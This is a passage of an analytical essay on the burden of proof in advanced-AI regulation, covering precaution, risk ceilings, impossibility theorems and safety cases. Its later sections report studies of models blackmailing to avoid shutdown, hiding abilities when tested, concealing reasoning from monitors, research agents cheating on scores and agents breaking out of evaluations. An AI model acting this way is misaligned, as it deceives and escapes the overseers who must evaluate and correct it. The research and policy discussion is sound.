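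In *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the US think tank Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) defended a version of the innovation principle. Under this version, governments would regulate only where markets, courts and existing laws are unlikely to be enough and the potential harms are "more than minor". ITIF opposed requiring companies to get government permission before they use AI. It accepted precaution for nuclear power because a mistake can be catastrophic, but it considered an AI catastrophe absurd and so did not extend the exception to AI. It called Elon Musk's warnings nonsense and quoted an AI researcher who said there was "no chance" of a robot takeover.

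ITIF's opposition to precaution for AI therefore depends on its factual claim that there is "no chance" of catastrophe. That claim has become very hard to defend now that agents have broken into other companies' systems, although the break-ins do not prove that a catastrophe is coming. Someone who accepts ITIF's principle but rejects that claim could favour treating the training run like a nuclear reactor. ITIF's *Ten Principles for Regulation That Does Not Harm AI Innovation* (2023) still warned that many proposed AI laws would probably harm innovation.

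The European Risk Forum, an industry-backed think tank, started the campaign for an innovation principle in the EU. On a mild reading, the principle requires only an assessment of a rule's effect on innovation, so the regulator in the plain case could record that a refusal would hold back research and then refuse anyway. On a strict reading, a bad effect on innovation would be a reason to drop the rule unless its supporters could show that it was necessary, which comes close to More's burden of proof. Thierer treats the proactionary principle, the innovation principle and permissionless innovation as different names for one idea, but on the mild reading the innovation principle does not assign the burden of proof to either side.

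### More and his allies on advanced AI since 2023

In a June 2023 essay, More set the "existential opportunity" of AI against its existential risk. He quoted a list of eight conditions for an AI catastrophe, including that the system be uncontrollable, deceptive and able to improve itself. If all eight are necessary, their probabilities multiply. With a 50% chance for each condition, given the ones before it, the chance of all eight is about 0.4%. In *The rise of AI*, the futurist David Wood (2023) criticised the essay's treatment of probability. He argued that AI could cause a catastrophe in many ways, including design flaws, hacking and unforeseen interactions between systems, so the probabilities should be added. Ten independent routes at 0.4% each would total nearly 4%.

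More replied in a comment that he had been uneasy about multiplying, and that adding makes sense for the full range of AI risks. He still thought his list of obstacles suited the scenario of AI doom. The disagreement matters for his proportionality test because the same danger may look negligible or significant depending on how many routes to it an analyst counts.

Wood also proposed that regulators distinguish harm from ruin, letting people make local mistakes and learn from them but taking a different approach when a failure could be global. More said he already favoured measures that would slow AI development compared with doing nothing, such as liability under existing law, product recalls and insurance. He opposed a central AI agency because he expects regulators to follow their own incentives or come under the influence of the industry they oversee. He gave US nuclear regulation as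 an example of the harm they do. He wrote that the principle "definitely begins with a presumption favoring freedom to innovate", which is a franker description than his claim of neutrality in 2006.

None of these measures lets a regulator directly refuse the training run. Insurance comes closest, because the training could not begin if the law required a developer to insure against a catastrophe and no insurer would sell the policy. But that requirement would in effect be strong precaution, with insurers instead of the regulator deciding whether the training could go ahead.

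In *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (2023), Ronald Bailey, a keynote participant at the 2004 summit, opposed a pause because doomsayers have so often been wrong. Their past errors are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of disaster, but they are weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody would be left to record a prediction that came true.

More returned to the harms of stopping in January 2026, in an online debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that building superintelligence with present methods would kill everyone. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose author is firmly pro-AI, reports that More emphasised the risk of not using artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities). He argued that ageing is killing everyone now alive and that such a system could help prevent this.

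Ageing is a known threat, and More's principle gives it the same standing as a technological one. But a cure from this particular system is as hypothetical as a catastrophe caused by it. If critics have to show a significant probability of harm, supporters should have to show a significant probability of a cure before that benefit counts for much. If a halt delays a cure, many people will die who might have lived, but later generations can still build the system, which would be impossible after an extinction.

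## Who must prove what when neither safety nor danger can be proved?

Max More puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction, while the Wingspread statement puts it on whoever proposes the activity. Which side bears the burden decides the outcome when neither safety nor danger can be proved. In many other disputes it makes little difference, because someone eventually finds out whether the activity is safe.

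### Four cases

Suppose a regulator wants to permit safe systems and stop dangerous ones. Safety is provable if the developer of a safe system could always show, before training it, that it is safe. Danger is provable if critics of a dangerous system could always show, in time to stop it, that it is dangerous. This gives four cases: both are provable, only safety is, only danger is, or neither is.

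| What people can prove beforehand | Result if the developer bears the burden | Result if the critics bear the burden |
|---|---|---|
| Both safety and danger | Safe systems go ahead and dangerous ones stop | Safe systems go ahead and dangerous ones stop |
| Safety only | Safe systems go ahead and dangerous ones stop | Every system goes ahead |
| Danger only | Every system stops | Safe systems go ahead and dangerous ones stop |
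| Neither | Every system stops | Every system goes ahead |

If both safety and danger can be proved, the burden of proof affects only who pays for the studies and who has to wait for them. If only one can be proved, the burden should fall on the side that could prove its claim if it were right. Only safety is provable for a program small enough for mathematicians to check completely. Its author can produce a proof, while critics might never find the one input that makes a faulty version fail. A new food ingredient is closer to the opposite case, because one severe allergic reaction shows a danger, but no number of harmless meals shows that nobody will ever react.

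By definition, nobody can show that an unassurable system is safe. Its critics can prove some things, such as that agents have broken out of tests, but they cannot prove that a system would cause an irreversible global catastrophe, because only the catastrophe itself would be conclusive proof. A burden of proof normally helps separate safe systems from dangerous ones, but here every system gets the same answer whatever the tests show. Choosing who bears the burden therefore amounts to choosing between banning all such systems and permitting them all.

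### Producing evidence, persuading and losing

"Burden of proof" covers producing the evidence, persuading the decision maker, and losing if the question stays open. These burdens can fall on different parties.

The International Court of Justice (2010) separated the duty to produce evidence from the burden of persuasion in a dispute over a pulp mill that Uruguay had authorised on the river it shares with Argentina. Argentina argued that a precautionary approach obliged Uruguay to prove that the mill would cause no significant damage. The court held instead that a party who asserts a fact must establish it, and that precaution might help to interpret the two countries' treaty but did not reverse the burden of proof. It expected Uruguay to supply relevant evidence in its possession, but Argentina still had to persuade the court, and it lost where its evidence fell short. For example, Argentina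 failed to convince the court that Uruguay had refused to coordinate measures to protect the river's ecology.

Uruguay also claimed that reversing the burden of proof would have made no difference, because the independent evidence in its favour was extensive. If that was right, the dispute belonged in the top row of the table.

An AI law could instead require the developer to hand over its test results, leave a public agency to argue from them that the training is too dangerous, and put the training on hold until a court decides. The agency would have to persuade the court, but the developer would have to wait while the question stayed open. If the law also let training begin after a year without a decision, the public would then bear the risk. Such a deadline is a procedural detail for a food additive, but it determines whether training goes ahead when nobody can ever show the system to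 be safe or dangerous.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) makes the strongest argument for splitting the burden. It distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by requiring a company to register a large model, assess its risks or report incidents. The paper accepts that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But it argues that the same ignorance is a reason to adopt process rules, because they produce the missing knowledge and the main drawback of applying one too widely is unnecessary paperwork. This is persuasive, and someone who favours the proactionary principle could accept most of it. But the argument deals only with producing evidence, and the regulator in the plain case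 could have every document the company owns and still not know whether to allow the training.

Bengio and colleagues report that companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025. These companies in effect applied a different burden of proof to each of two decisions. Doubt about a model's safety was enough reason to add safeguards, but not enough to withhold the model.

### The case for putting the burden on developers

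The best-known argument about information comes from a dispute over nuclear tests. In 1995, France was testing weapons beneath Pacific atolls, and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen a 1974 case about earlier French tests. The court refused by 12 votes to 3 because the 1974 judgment was about tests in the atmosphere. Christopher Weeramantry was one of the dissenting judges, and the court published his opinion with its order (International Court of Justice, 1995).

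Weeramantry observed that when one party threatens another with irreversible environmental damage, the information needed to prove it "may largely be in the hands of the party causing or threatening the damage". New Zealand complained that France had allowed only three limited investigations at Mururoa atoll and none at Fangataufa, where the larger explosions took place. Weeramantry thought the law could not protect the environment unless it made up for the complaining party's disadvantage. He thought that if that party makes out a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to call for an answer, the burden of proof should shift to those who say the activity is safe.

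Weeramantry thought this approach was well enough established for the court to act on, but he did not rely on it. He put the burden of proof on New Zealand and found that it had made out a prima facie case anyway.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* applies the same reasoning to AI. It argues that developers should fully understand the threat from their products before selling them, and that governments should withhold authorisation until they do. It also concedes that reversing the burden of proof lacks sufficient international support. The argument is weak as a statement of current law because it rests largely on a dissent, and the same court later declined, in the pulp mill judgment that the paper cites, to conclude that precaution reverses the burden.

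The information argument is better as an argument about what the law should be, but it supports less than it seems to. New Zealand was willing to settle for a ruling that France must carry out an environmental impact assessment before testing. Weeramantry noted that if the tests were as safe as France claimed, an assessment would confirm this and New Zealand's claim would fail. He assumed that France could find out whether the tests were safe. An AI company knows far more than its critics about how it trained and tested a system, but it may be just as unable as they are to say whether the system would escape control. The information argument is therefore a strong reason to make developers produce evidence, but a much weaker reason to make them lose when the evidence does not exist.

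Companies that buy AI systems also have to make a safety case, with less information than the developer had. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) discusses a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing its own goals. The claim covered only use inside Google. A customer does not get Google's monitoring with the model and has to build its own controls. In other safety-critical industries, component suppliers state the conditions under which their products are safe to use, and AI developers could be required to do the same.

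A better reason to give developers the burden of persuasion as well is that they choose what to build. A company that cannot assure the safety of one system can propose a smaller one, or one that is easier to check, while its critics can only respond to what it proposes. A company that loses when the evidence is inconclusive has a strong incentive to develop methods of assurance, whereas one that wins by default may profit from knowing less. Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers commonly advise companies against writing down dangers, because the documents can hurt them in court. Requiring documentation reduces the incentive to leave dangers unrecorded, though a company could still avoid research that might produce unwelcome results.

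Developers also create the risk, while other people bear most of it. Weeramantry extended this concern to future generations, since some radioactive products of the tests remain dangerous for thousands of years and people not yet born cannot object. This imbalance is close to decisive in an ordinary pollution case, where the neighbours breathe the factory's smoke while its owner takes the profit. It is less decisive for advanced AI, because the people at risk might also live longer thanks to the system. But nobody has asked them whether they would accept the chance of a catastrophe in exchange, and they have no practical way to opt out.

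### What medicines and aircraft show

U.S. drug law already works this way. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs*, nobody may sell a new drug across state lines without an approved application, which must include full reports of safety investigations. The eCFR's *Refusal to approve an NDA* (new drug application) lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refuse a drug if test results show that it is unsafe or if they "do not show that the drug product is safe". The FDA may also refuse a drug because there is too little information to decide whether it is safe.

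The regulation also requires adequate tests by "all methods reasonably applicable". A company that ran every available test would meet that requirement, but the FDA could still refuse the drug if the results were inconclusive. An AI developer held to the same rule could not defend itself by saying it had run every available test.

Aircraft makers likewise have to show that their designs comply with safety rules. *AC 25.1309-1B*, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells them to assume that any single part of a system may fail during a flight, however unlikely that is, and to make sure that the failure would not be catastrophic. Most of these designs can pass, as can many drugs. A drug company can try a small dose on a few volunteers, and an aircraft maker can test an engine on the ground. Because makers can usually prove that these products are safe, putting the burden on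 them adds expense and delay but doesn't end the industry. The same rule would stop every unassurable AI system. The precedents therefore support putting the burden on developers where a safe product could pass, but they don't settle what to do where none could.

Still, the FDA does not approve a drug that its maker has been unable to test. The maker has to find another way to test it or develop a different drug. If the way companies now build AI is the only reason its safety cannot be assured, a regulator could reasonably treat AI companies the same way.

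An approval system also needs someone competent to judge the evidence. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes approval regulation for the most advanced AI, but recommends that governments take several preparatory steps first. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would require developers to demonstrate safety, but adds that governments must develop the ability to evaluate what companies tell them. Otherwise, a developer might meet its burden of proof with a document that nobody in the agency can criticise.

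### The case for putting the burden on those who want restrictions

Opponents of this arrangement point out that no number of successful tests can prove that a system will never fail. The space shuttle Challenger had completed nine missions before it broke apart on its tenth. If each launch had carried the same independent risk, nine successes would have been compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% at the usual 95% confidence level.

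This objection defeats any rule that requires proof of no harm, but not one that requires only assurance. It also applies to the critics, since asking them to prove conclusively that an unprecedented event will happen is as unreasonable as asking the developer to prove that it never will.

Another objection is that putting the burden on developers favours the status quo without argument. Nobody has to prove that a world without the new system is safe, although people in that world die of diseases that it might help to cure. The objection is serious, but it is unclear which side the status quo favours here, because companies are already building more capable systems every few months and the critics want that to change. *Taking control* (2023), a proposal for preventing human extinction from AI, argues that company policies built around tests for dangerous capabilities reverse the burden of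 proof, because they let companies keep building larger systems until the tests find a danger.

Under the legal maxim behind the pulp mill judgment, the claimant must prove the claim, but who counts as the claimant depends on the system. In a lawsuit it is the person who objects to the activity, while in a licensing system it is the company that wants the licence. A judge can therefore apply the maxim only once a society has chosen between lawsuits and licences, and the two sides disagree about that choice. According to Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, regulators generally bore the burden of proof before the precautionary principle spread. That is some evidence of what people used to consider fair, although medicines had long been an exception.

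The most reasonable argument for putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions is that coercion needs a justification, and the more it takes away, the stronger that justification must be. Casper and colleagues quote an article by 17 researchers who want "highly committal policy" to meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues also quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate them. A halt to AI training would be a very committal policy, and it would be wrong to impose one because of a made-up story.

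This argument justifies asking critics for a credible mechanism and some evidence that parts of it have already happened, but not for a measured probability. The lack of data favors neither side, because it prevents anyone from calibrating an estimate that the risk is high or that it is negligible. Casper and colleagues also warn about the history of such demands. In 1965, a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows how an industry can exploit a high standard of proof, but it does not show that AI is as dangerous as tobacco.

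Finally, More and others prefer liability for harm already done, which is appealing because nobody has to prove anything about the future. This works well for most harms from AI, such as a faulty medical program that injures patients, but for the catastrophe in the plain case it amounts to permission to go ahead.

On balance, developers should produce the evidence, and they should probably also have to persuade others that the system is safe, because they can change its design. If nobody can settle the question, whether the decision should go against them depends on how much worse it would be to permit a dangerous system than to stop a safe one.

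### Does a lower standard of proof solve the problem?

Supporters of strong precaution can fairly reply that it does not require certainty, and that criminal courts and the FDA do not either. But a standard of proof below certainty can still be extremely strict, and the familiar standards vary widely in strictness.

No aircraft or medicine could meet the standard "no harm will occur", because it leaves no room for doubt. "Beyond reasonable doubt" has no official number, but some scholars translate it as a probability above 99%. That is a strict standard for imprisoning one person, but it is far too weak for showing that a system will not kill everyone, because a remaining risk of 1% would mean 80 million expected deaths.

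A numerical ceiling can be much stricter than the criminal standard. *Affirmative safety* suggests, purely as an illustration, that developers should have to keep the risk of widespread loss of control below one in 100,000. That limit is a thousand times lower than 1%, but would still allow almost 80,000 expected deaths if everyone were at risk. For comparison, designers of US reactors must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years.

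Such a figure means little unless regulators also specify the period and the systems it covers. A risk of one in 100,000 per year adds up to about one in 1,000 over a century. If a hundred systems each carried that risk independently, the combined risk would be about one in 1,000 in a single year. Regulators would also have to decide how much risk the benefits could justify.

A ceiling also raises the question of how sure anyone has to be of the risk calculation. Suppose an analyst is 99% confident that a system's yearly risk is one in 100,000, but sees a 1% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the risk is one in ten. The overall risk is then about one in 1,000, a hundred times the ceiling, and nearly all of it comes from doubt about the analysis. A developer could improve the system for years without reducing this figure much, unless people also came to understand the system better.

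### Why a ceiling needs a way of measuring

Aviation applies a very low ceiling on accident risk by dividing it among the failures that could cause an accident. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the target is less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems together. If about 100 failure conditions could each cause a fatal accident, each may occur at most once in a billion flight hours, which is the industry's best-known figure.

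A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so engineers calculate failure rates this low from the failure rates of parts rather than by observing one aircraft. If two independent parts each fail about once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is about one in 10 billion. The calculation works only because engineers know which failures to look for, have measured how often the parts fail, and have good reasons to think that one failure will not cause the other.

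No one can yet do the same for a very capable AI system. Nobody has a complete list of the ways it might cause a catastrophe, and there are no measured rates for its behavior in unfamiliar situations. Using a second copy to watch the first is also less reassuring than installing a second engine, because both copies have the same training and may make the same mistake.

Aviation regulators have faced a milder version of this problem. In 1998, an advisory group worried that the usual methods of analysis might not adequately cover complex systems that depend on software. According to the FAA, regulators and manufacturers added development assurance, a planned effort to find and correct errors in the requirements, design and implementation. The FAA also insists that numbers should supplement engineering judgement, not replace it. AI developers could learn from this, but the method relies on people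 writing down what each part should do and then building it that way. Training produces a system with no such design for an inspector to check.

Testing the whole system directly would avoid the need for a design. To show with 95% confidence that the system fails in fewer than one in 100,000 trials, a developer needs about 300,000 trials without a failure. For an everyday fault, such as giving the wrong dose of a medicine, a computer could run that many trials quickly. But the trials have to be independent and resemble real use. For a catastrophe, this would mean giving the system 300,000 real opportunities to cause one.

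Some who want developers to bear the burden of proof admit that developers cannot meet it. *Taking control* would prohibit AI development above a certain amount of computing power without affirmative evidence of safety, but concedes that experts "do not know how to show affirmative safety". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a plan for a single joint project to build human-level AI, proposes that the project's technical teams make a safety case to its board before passing each of a series of thresholds. It accepts that full safety cases are not yet possible for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. In August 2026, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* still reported no known safety case claiming that a model was harmless in every setting because it was aligned.

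These proposals are consistent, and the plan for a joint project states the result openly. If a developer must show that its system is below a numerical risk ceiling but cannot measure the risk, the ceiling has the same effect as a ban, even though it sounds more moderate than a demand for certainty. Unlike a ban that results from a demand for certainty, this one would end if someone invented a way to measure the risk.

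Shifting the burden of proof to critics would not make the risk ceiling more useful. They would need the same missing measurements to show that a system's risk was above one in 100,000, so every system would go ahead.

Regulators could lower the standard of proof to fit the existing evidence, for instance by asking only for a prima facie case. Critics could then meet it by pointing to agents that have broken out of tests. But the company could meet an equally low standard by pointing to years of useful work by its earlier models. If both sides meet the standard, the regulator needs a further rule to choose between them. Under Weeramantry's rule, once the critics had made a prima facie case, the company would have to prove that the system is safe, which it cannot do. A legislature could just as easily require the critics to prove danger once the company had made its case, and they would also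 fail.

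## Can the safety of advanced AI be assured?

The burden of proof would matter much less if the developer of a safe system could show that it was safe. Some kinds of assurance are mathematically impossible. Others are hard to provide because of the way companies now train AI, or because nobody has gathered the evidence yet.

### What the impossibility proofs rule out

Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can correctly sort every program into safe and unsafe. A checker can still avoid approving any unsafe program if it is allowed to reject some safe ones. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, by Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita, describes a trilemma for AI systems that can run any computation: no checker can be all three of sound (it never approves an unsafe system), complete (it approves every safe one) and fast enough to use.

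Programmers often give up completeness, since many compilers reject code that would run correctly because they cannot confirm this in advance. A regulator who follows strong precaution makes the same choice, blocking some safe systems to avoid permitting unsafe ones. Under Rice's theorem, that regulator can still approve a system that comes with a proof, but some safe systems will never be approved.

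Real computers are finite, which suggests a way around the theorem. In 2025, Melo and colleagues argued that if developers build AI systems that always halt, someone could in principle check every possible run. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that this works for one fixed machine, but the check may take too long to be practical. Even 300 on-off switches have more possible settings than the observable universe has atoms. In 1950, Boris Trakhtenbrot proved a theorem that rules out any general procedure for certifying what holds across all finite machines, which matters if a system could turn itself into any of them.

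Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite their own code. No algorithm can determine, for every such system, whether a safety property that holds now will still hold after the next rewrite. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have lasting certification. A second AI could not solve the problem by supervising the first, because the second would need certifying too.

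The theorem does not support quite such a broad conclusion. Suppose a system can rewrite everything except a small fixed program that cuts every message to 100 characters. However long the system keeps changing, nobody will receive a longer message from it. Gumbau Mezquita counts devices like this as a sacrifice of generality, which is fair, but a developer might gladly make that sacrifice. The supervisor can also be less capable than the system if the system has to supply a proof with each change, because a simple program can check a proof that it could never have found.

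Specifying what such a proof should show is much harder. A mathematician can prove that a program never sends a long message, but whether it ever contributes to a catastrophe depends on the rest of the world. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds. This looks harmless until a pathogen appears that relies on a closely related binding, a danger nobody could have found by inspecting the program.

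Monitoring a running system also has limits. Großmann cites a 2021 proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no program can always determine whether a sufficiently expressive system is about to cause harm. In 2026, Ball and colleagues constructed language models for which no efficient filter can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They designed these models to be hard cases, so the result does not show that filters fail on ordinary models. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that there are further barriers to finding, learning, storing and checking safe behaviour.

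The most practically important limit in Großmann's survey is Agarwal's result that finite observations cannot, in general, certify behaviour over an unlimited range of inputs. Most evidence about today's AI systems consists of finite observations. These observations can still support a judgement that failures are rare, provided good behaviour in the tests carries over to other situations.

### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

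In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI models from several companies sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried to train this behaviour out of older Claude models. They used three test scenarios that tempted a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 did one of these things in 22% of runs.

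The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests, but the rate fell only to 15%. When they used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient training data was quite different from the tests. It consisted of conversations in which the AI gave thoughtful advice to a person facing an ethical dilemma and was never tempted itself. Training on these conversations cut the rate to about zero with roughly one twenty-eighth as much data as the best training on test-like examples.

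In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave) and on stories about AIs behaving well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Further training of a similar model by trial and error did not erase the benefits.

These results are encouraging because the models improved in situations unlike their training. Assurance would be hopeless if training could only teach a model to pass tests it had practised. But the same study shows that good scores can be misleading. Training on examples that resembled the tests improved the test scores without reducing misbehaviour on separate audits. According to the study, this makes misalignment harder to detect while doing little to reduce it.

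Claude Sonnet 4.5 illustrates the problem. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that its measured rate of misalignment unexpectedly dropped to 0% in Anthropic's existing tests. One worry was that the model could tell when it was being tested, so during an audit a team led by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey adjusted its internal workings to counteract this. Kutasov and colleagues add that the model had trained on scenarios like the blackmail test. It almost never misbehaved on that test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than later models.

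Other experiments suggest that models can score better on tests than their ordinary behaviour warrants. Großmann reports that when Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on texts about how evaluations work, the models refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks. Other researchers found that training a model against a monitor that reads its reasoning can teach it to hide what it is doing.

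In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The results from May are compatible with this, since "often" allows for some methods that work well. But to assure a system's safety, a developer has to know beforehand whether its training will generalize, and Kutasov and colleagues do not fully understand why their best methods worked. They also say that their audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose catastrophic action, and that aligning superintelligent AI is still unsolved.

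### Can AI do the missing research?

If the obstacle is a shortage of research, AI systems might do more of it. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes an experiment in which teams of five Claude agents worked on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and the invention of facts. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a small open model for about half an hour on one chip. It then saw its scores and tried again, repeating the process for up to 48 hours. The researchers hid one benchmark for each failure from the agents to check whether the improvements were real.

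The leading method for each of the ten failures beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents did better than 28 experienced safety researchers, who had proposed ideas for seven of the failures. On deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human researchers. This comparison favors the agents because the human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the results.

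In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet's best attempt scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released version of Opus, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

These are impressive results for problems that researchers can already measure. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to open-ended research, where no benchmark shows whether an answer is right. Some dangerous failures may have no benchmark because they are too new or were too minor in weaker models. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to get a lucky score. The researchers reported no methods from these attempts, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

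In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that learning to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work, and that human researchers are few and slow. If AI could do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts, the work could be done much faster. Carlsmith thinks that automating the research could fail, but that people can do a lot to improve the odds.

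*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) makes the most serious objection, arguing that automated research could produce a "catastrophically misleading" safety case even if no AI agent tried to sabotage it. A forum version with the same title attributes part of the danger to correlated errors. Copies of one model share the same training, and the people who check their work share biases too. If three independent studies each had a 10% chance of missing a fatal flaw, all three would miss it in one case in a thousand, but if they all relied on the same mistaken assumption, they could all miss it in one case in ten.

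People already find automated research difficult to check. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact, reports that a single run produced a couple of hundred batches of dense, jargon-filled output. Researchers who read them often formed wrong impressions. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI write-ups that convinced AI reviewers that unfinished work was complete, occasionally even when the reviewers had been told to look for exactly that kind of cheating.

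Automation therefore helps most with failures that people can already measure. The hard part of assuring the safety of a system far more capable than any before it is knowing whether they are measuring the right things. Faster research could make people confident in the system's safety before they know this.

### What goes into a safety case

A safety case for an advanced model must connect measurements like these to a claim about a particular use. The developer starts with a main claim, such as that the model will not cause severe harm when used inside one company. It then divides this claim into smaller ones until each rests on evidence, and states its assumptions. Reviewers look for defeaters, which are reasons a step in the argument might fail, and the developer must answer them or admit the remaining doubt.

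A developer can argue in three broad ways that a model will not cause severe harm: the model is unable to, safeguards would stop it, or it is aligned and would not try. Google DeepMind's case about scheming relied mainly on inability. The company argued that a supervised model would need great stealth and some awareness of its situation to cause severe harm, and that tests showed the model lacked both. Reviewers found that the tests gave only weak support to these claims. For example, a model that recognised a test could have hidden its abilities.

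Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues build on that review in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*. They expect that arguments from inability will fail for the most capable systems, given the stealth OpenAI's agents showed in the Hugging Face break-in. They also worry that decision-makers will approve safety cases they do not understand, especially if AI wrote them. Their method requires decision-makers to show that they can explain the argument, challenge it and predict how it would change if the facts changed. Decision-makers must also list what they do not understand and say whether the decision depends on it.

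A small team tried the method over 12 weeks on an imaginary robot maker that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They could not make a convincing case for the original plan to use the agent throughout the company. So they limited it to product development, added safeguards, and had the company decide only whether to keep investing in safeguards and evidence. According to the trial's notes, such decisions might repeat indefinitely, until someone had to approve or reject the system while still unsure whether it was safe.

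Barrett and colleagues also considered a much harder decision, whether governments should sign a treaty against building superintelligence. They based their analysis on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and divided its argument into four claims: present techniques can produce superintelligence, the result would not be aligned with human survival, it would overpower human control, and nobody could try again after the first fatal failure. The case for a treaty also requires that a treaty is the best way to avoid the catastrophe and that governments must act now, two claims they think the book argues far less fully.

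The team only sketched this second case. They found the method useful for exposing assumptions, such as the book's assumption that developers will keep using present training methods. But there is no superintelligence to measure, so much of the evidence was theory and analogy. They suspected that nobody could dismiss every serious objection to the book's argument. They also ran out of time to write the statement in which a head of government would show that they understood the decision. Leaders usually defer to experts on such matters, but the team pointed out that there are no experts on superintelligence yet because it does not exist.

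This modest exercise cannot show whether superintelligence would be safe, but it gives some support to the view that neither side can fully prove its case. Yudkowsky and Soares may be unable to answer every objection to their argument, but a developer would have to answer every serious objection to its own safety case, including the ones they raise.

### Who thinks assurance is within reach?

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that human extinction is the expected outcome of building superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods". MIRI expects such a system to pursue goals, very probably the wrong ones. Barrett and colleagues take the book's reasons to be that developers can neither specify nor inspect the goals that training produces, and that almost any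 goal gives a system a reason to seek power. A system could therefore be lethal even if it were merely indifferent to people.

Some experiments support part of this argument. In one, trained agents played a computer game competently in new settings but pursued the wrong goal. Barrett and colleagues note that these were narrow systems, and that researchers dispute how far the findings apply to language models. Kutasov's experiments are some evidence against the argument, because they show that training can shape a model's behaviour well beyond its examples. But they do not reveal what goals the model has, and MIRI's argument concerns systems far more capable than any Kutasov's team tested.

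Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, is pessimistic for a different reason. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he expects many basic disagreements to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course. Because so much is unresolved, he estimates a chance of about 50% that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone, though he does not claim this figure is precise. He therefore wants a pause in AI development now.

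According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Irving thinks a system could kill everyone if it were good enough at hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other agents. He considers these skills very close to the ones companies deliberately train for. If that is right, developers cannot easily keep a system safe by leaving out the dangerous skills.

Irving does not think assurance is impossible. TIME's 2024 profile *Geoffrey Irving* reports that he thought alignment was solvable but that researchers were making progress too slowly. He may be too pessimistic about what people can learn in time, since tests have already settled some smaller disputes, such as whether agents would break out of an evaluation. But a developer cannot complete a safety case that depends on unsettled disputes, even if someone might settle them later.

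The more hopeful researchers mostly make claims about progress. Kutasov and colleagues expect their methods to keep working on future Claude models, and Chen and colleagues think that automated alignment training could soon be practical for well-understood failures. Neither group claims that anyone can assure the safety of a superintelligence today. Their disagreement with less hopeful researchers is therefore about how quickly this will change, and whether it will change before someone builds one.

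### How long would a refusal last?

If a regulator refuses a system only because evidence is missing, and people know how to gather that evidence, the regulator can list what it needs. For the robot maker's coding agent, the list would include trials of the safeguards that the team had designed but not tested. Kutasov's results suggest adding tests that outsiders write and the developer never sees, because scores on familiar tests can improve while other behaviour stays the same.

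The company's problem in the plain case is deeper because nobody can predict how well its methods will work on a much more capable system. Waiting would achieve little there unless someone funded research into other ways to build or check such systems.

Much of this research could continue during a refusal. Chen and colleagues did most of their experiments on small models, and the agents that helped them already existed. But a method that carries over to a model 4.7 times larger may still fail on a system with abilities that nobody has seen. Researchers would probably need to scale up in steps and check at each one whether their predictions had held.

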